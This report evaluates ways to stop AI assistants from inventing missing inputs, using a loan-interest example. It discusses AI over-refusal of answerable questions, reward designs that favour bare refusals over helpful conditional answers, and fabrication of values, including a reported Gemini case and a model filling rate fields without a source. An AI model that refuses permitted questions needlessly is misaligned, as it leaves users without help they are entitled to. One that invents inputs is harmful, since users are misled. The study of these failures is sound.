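If an assistant keeps inventing values for missing inputs, its developer can rewrite the prompt, retrain the model or hand the calculation to ordinary code. Each of these changes can reduce fabrication, but can also make the assistant decline questions it used to answer correctly. The results on questions with all their inputs therefore matter as much as the results on questions with missing inputs.

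### Telling the model to check first

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to check the data before answering. Yadav and colleagues tried this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, using their records with vague field names. Their data-match check required the model to first state what the question asked for and what each field measured.

| Outcome on 53 questions with a vague record | Without the check | With the check |
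|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions back to the user | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |
| Appropriate responses of any kind | 12 | 29 |

The model gave fewer wrong figures mainly because it answered less often. Many of its questions were reasonable, so appropriate responses rose, but a system that asked every time would have scored 41. When the records had clear labels and no question was needed, the model still asked in 21 of 53 cases, and its wrong answers on those records went from 8 to 9.

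By the team's calculation, the check is better than both doing nothing and always asking only if a needless question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. A borrower about to pay the wrong interest would gladly answer a question to avoid it, so always asking would serve that borrower better than the check.

The team concludes that the check needs a rule that lets the model answer when the data match. For the loan, the rule could be "If every input has a value and a source, calculate the interest." Nobody has tested that wording, but *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar prompt. It told two reasoning models to check for missing information, report any gap and otherwise answer briefly. The models declined roughly three times as many incomplete questions as before, while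 their accuracy on complete ones fell by about three percentage points. The models and questions differed from those in the mutual-fund study, so the instruction to answer when nothing is missing may not explain the better result.

Examples in the prompt can also help. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave models five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B declined about as many unanswerable questions as it did without the examples (46%, compared with 47%), but the share in which it also correctly explained the problem rose from 2% to 37%. In the borrower's case, such an explanation would say that S is missing.

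### Rewarding a refusal that names the gap

Liang and colleagues also trained a model, Abstain-R1, to refuse and explain why. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, and trained it on 4,600 worked responses written by a larger one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and learns from a score for each. About 70% of the questions in this stage were answerable, and most were mathematical. Responses received the following scores, plus one point if they followed the required format.

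| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right reason | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right reason | Not possible | 1 |

A second small model judged whether the reason Abstain-R1 gave matched a reference. In a sample of 174 explanations, it rejected 94 that a stronger judge accepted and accepted only 2 that the stronger judge rejected. This strictness made it harder for Abstain-R1 to earn points with a vague reason.

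The scores determine how sure the model should be before it refuses. Suppose it always calculates the interest correctly when no input is missing, and let u be the probability that one is missing. Answering scores 1 − u on average. If the model can name the missing input, refusing scores u − (1 − u) on average, which is higher only when u is above two-thirds. If it can't, the threshold rises to 87%. Without the −1 for a needless refusal, the first threshold would drop to one-half.

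The team tested the models on about 2,900 questions, including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with five examples | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
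| Trained without the −1 penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with five examples | 66.2% | 60.1% | 70.8% | 15.0% |

Abstain-R1 declined far more unanswerable questions than the original model, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose. But the training also improved its mathematics, so this comparison understates the harm from learning to refuse. The version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right and declined almost none. Compared with that version, learning to refuse lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points and raised over-refusal by about 20.

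The penalty for needless refusals mattered, since over-refusal reached 36.2% without it. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B, given only a few examples in its prompt, beat Abstain-R1 on every measure except the share of unanswerable questions it declined. A developer who can afford a larger model may therefore not need this training.

The effect on over-refusal also varied by subject. Over-refusal fell from 4.5% to 0.4% in mathematics but rose from 21.5% to 39.0% in world knowledge. In reading comprehension, it rose from 23.5% to 29.0%, while correct refusals rose from 2.5% to 76.0%. The loan question requires both reading and arithmetic, so we can't tell from either the mathematics or the reading result what would happen there.

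In the loan example, the reward also gives no extra credit for a conditional answer. The reply "I don't know. What is S?" earns full marks, and adding the formula and the $81,250 minimum earns nothing more. Training on this reward could teach a model to leave out the part of the reply that helps the borrower most.

### Making the model decide before it calculates

Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve for cases where a model detects that a number is missing but answers anyway. The model first checks what the question provides and writes a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and decline to answer.

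The team first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning on the missing-premise problems that Fan and colleagues had written. A response earned points for using the format, being consistent with its own verdict, and being correct. It lost a point for declining a complete question. A small adjustment favoured shorter responses when the model wrongly answered an incomplete question, and longer ones when it failed on a complete question.

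The tests combined missing-premise problems with history, mathematics, science and medical questions from AbstentionBench. "Plain rewards" in the table means reinforcement learning that scored only the final response, without the verdict.

| Model and method | Incomplete: gap noticed | Incomplete: declined | Complete: correct | Complete: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
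| With the checking prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% | 0.4% |
| With plain rewards | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| With the checking prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| With plain rewards | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% | 5.3% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models declined to answer almost every time they noticed a gap in the inputs. This is partly built into the format, because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop there. Noticing the gap is harder. The training made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B much better at this, but Qwen3 did no better than with the prompt and still missed about 27% of the gaps.

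For Qwen3, the prompt may be a better choice than training. If 100 of 1,000 questions lack an input, then at the rates in the table, Judge-Then-Solve would correctly decline about 7 more incomplete questions than the prompt would, but needlessly decline about 37 more complete ones. The case for training is stronger for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with about 36 more correct refusals and 65 more needless ones. The team ran each training setup only once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

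Stopping at the verdict cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's average response to an incomplete question from about 2,600 tokens to 349. But on the loan question, the model would stop before working out the formula or the minimum. Developers would need to let it continue with whatever doesn't depend on S, which the team did not test.

### Choosing between answering, asking and abstaining

A model that can only answer or decline cannot treat a missing rate that the user could find on the borrower's notice differently from next spring's rate, which the user can't know yet. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to answer when nothing is missing, ask when the user could supply what is missing, and abstain when no reply from the user would help.

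Baidya trained Mistral-7B, an older open model, on 9,000 examples from four existing datasets, including ShARC's questions about government rules and a set of questions about confidentiality agreements. On 5,218 test examples, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and 32.6% for asking, an average of 55.6%. The best of three systems that used Mistral-7B without this training averaged 35.3%.

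That gain is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the trained model and the untrained systems had different test sets. The trained model also received a list of missing facts with each question, and the list was always empty when the correct action was to answer. This appears to give away much of the solution. In the loan question, it would be like adding the note "Missing: S", when the main difficulty is noticing that S is missing.

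The abstract also reports that the trained model cut the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8%, but the results table lists 33.8% for one of the untrained systems. The paper gives no hallucination or over-refusal rate for the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training reduced fabrication without causing too many refusals.

The model chose the right action in 78.4% of standalone questions but only 25.6% of those within a conversation. Baidya attributes the gap to a length limit that cut off earlier messages. When a borrower replies "4.30%" to a question about S, the exchange becomes a conversation, so this weakness would appear just after the borrower supplies the missing value.

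### Leaving the number to code

A different approach is to stop the model from producing the figure. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a design for systems whose users can't check the working, such as a sales manager who asks a company database for last week's figures. A language model may interpret the request, ask for missing details and word the reply. Only fixed code may decide whether the system can handle the request, and retrieve or calculate the value. Before the code retrieves or calculates anything, the system restates the question in ordinary language and the user confirms it.

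If a request doesn't fit any question the code can express, the system declines it and lists the nearest questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention. The system doesn't need to estimate its own confidence, because the code can't run a request that lacks a required part.

A calculator for Marrowby's loan could work like this:

1. The model reads the question and picks one of a few calculations, such as the interest due, the least possible interest or the cost of a higher margin.
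2. Code checks that every field the calculation requires has a value from a permitted source.
3. The calculator displays "Interest on $10,000,000 for 90 days from 1 June 2026, with S at 4.30% from Quillon Bank's notice of 1 June", and the borrower confirms.
4. Code calculates $176,250 and inserts it into the reply, so that the model can't miscopy it.

| Field | Permitted source | Check |
|---|---|---|
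| Principal, margin, floor and day count | The agreement | A person approves them once, against the clauses |
| Loan period | The borrower's question | The borrower confirms the dates |
| Value of S | The bank's notice or an approved rate feed | Code compares it with the original record |
| Date of S | The same record | It matches the date the agreement requires |
| Source of S | The same record | The notice is on file, or the feed is on the approved list |

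If S is missing, the code does not calculate the interest due, but it can still return the formula and the minimum. It answers questions that don't need S as usual.

The first row of the table includes a person because a loan agreement states figures such as the margin in clauses, whereas the figures in Wu's setting are already in labelled tables. Someone or something has to read the margin out of the clause, and if a model misreads 2.75% as 2.57%, the total will be wrong even though code did the arithmetic.

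Wu based the design on a system he led at Apple from 2021 to 2024, but the paper deliberately omits all quantitative performance data, including accuracy and adoption. The case for the design therefore rests on logic, with no evidence of how often such a system gets a figure wrong or refuses a reasonable request.

The calculator will refuse some answerable questions. If Marrowby asks what it would owe after repaying $2 million halfway through the period, the calculator declines because it accepts only one principal. The agreement and the question may contain everything needed, in which case this is over-refusal. A developer can add the calculation, but writing and checking it makes much more sense for a bank with thousands of similar loans than for someone with a single unusual contract.

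### An invented rate can still get in

Requiring a field to be filled doesn't guarantee that its value is true. Under Wu's rules, the part of the system that interprets requests "must not invent values to fill gaps", but that part may be a language model, which can break this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar error when it recorded an investor as "resident" although the profile contained no such fact.

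In the loan calculator, a model could enter "4.30%", "1 June 2026" and "Quillon Bank notice" without having seen any notice. All three fields would be filled, and the code would return $176,250. The borrower might well confirm the calculation, and the result may seem more trustworthy than an ordinary fabrication because a calculator produced it.

To close this loophole, the model must not be able to write to the three fields for S. It can specify which rate to look up, and the code then copies the value and date from the feed or the borrower's uploaded notice. If the borrower types the rate instead, the code should copy it directly from the borrower's message and label it "supplied by the borrower". Yadav and colleagues similarly recommend taking facts about investors from the records or the investor and never accepting a default from the model, though they did not test that rule as a whole.

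The date check is still necessary when the source is real, because it stops the code from using an old rate such as the 5.30% in the outdated illustration.

### A before-and-after test

A tester can check whether a remedy works by running the assistant on 100 questions with missing inputs, and on versions of the same questions with all inputs present, before and after applying the remedy. The questions should be about agreements that nobody used to develop the remedy.

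It helps to compare the result with that of a deliberately useless remedy. Suppose the assistant originally fabricates on 60 of the missing-input questions and gets 92 twins right. A program then replaces a random half of its totals with "There is not enough information." The table compares this program with a remedy that detects missing inputs.

| | Before | After the coin | After a useful remedy |
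|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-input questions with a fabrication | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Twins right | 92 | 46 | 88 |
| Twins wrong | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Twins declined | 0 | 50 | 5 |

Both remedies halve the fabrication rate, so they would look equally good in a report that gave only that rate. But refusing on a coin flip also removes half of the correct answers, while the useful remedy removes about 4% of them. A remedy that removes similar shares of fabrications and correct answers only makes the model refuse more often.

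One of the untrained systems in Baidya's study comes close to this. It used fixed thresholds and an extra check of whether the documents were sufficient, and it had the 33.8% hallucination rate that the abstract credits to training. It asked for clarification in 40% of the cases that called for it, compared with 2% for the basic system. The published figures imply that it answered 51% of the questions it should not have answered, down from 64%, but it also tried to answer fewer of the answerable questions, 61% instead of 74%. It therefore removed about 21% of the unsupported answers and 18% of the legitimate ones. By the same measure, Judge-Then-Solve removed 86% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers to incomplete questions and about 5% of its correct answers to complete ones.

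The test should also include questions that lack S but can be answered without it. Otherwise, an assistant that declines whenever S is missing could still get every twin right.

The tester should also count conditional answers before and after the change. If a remedy replaces conditional answers with bare refusals, the fabrication and over-refusal rates stay the same, but the borrower no longer gets the formula.
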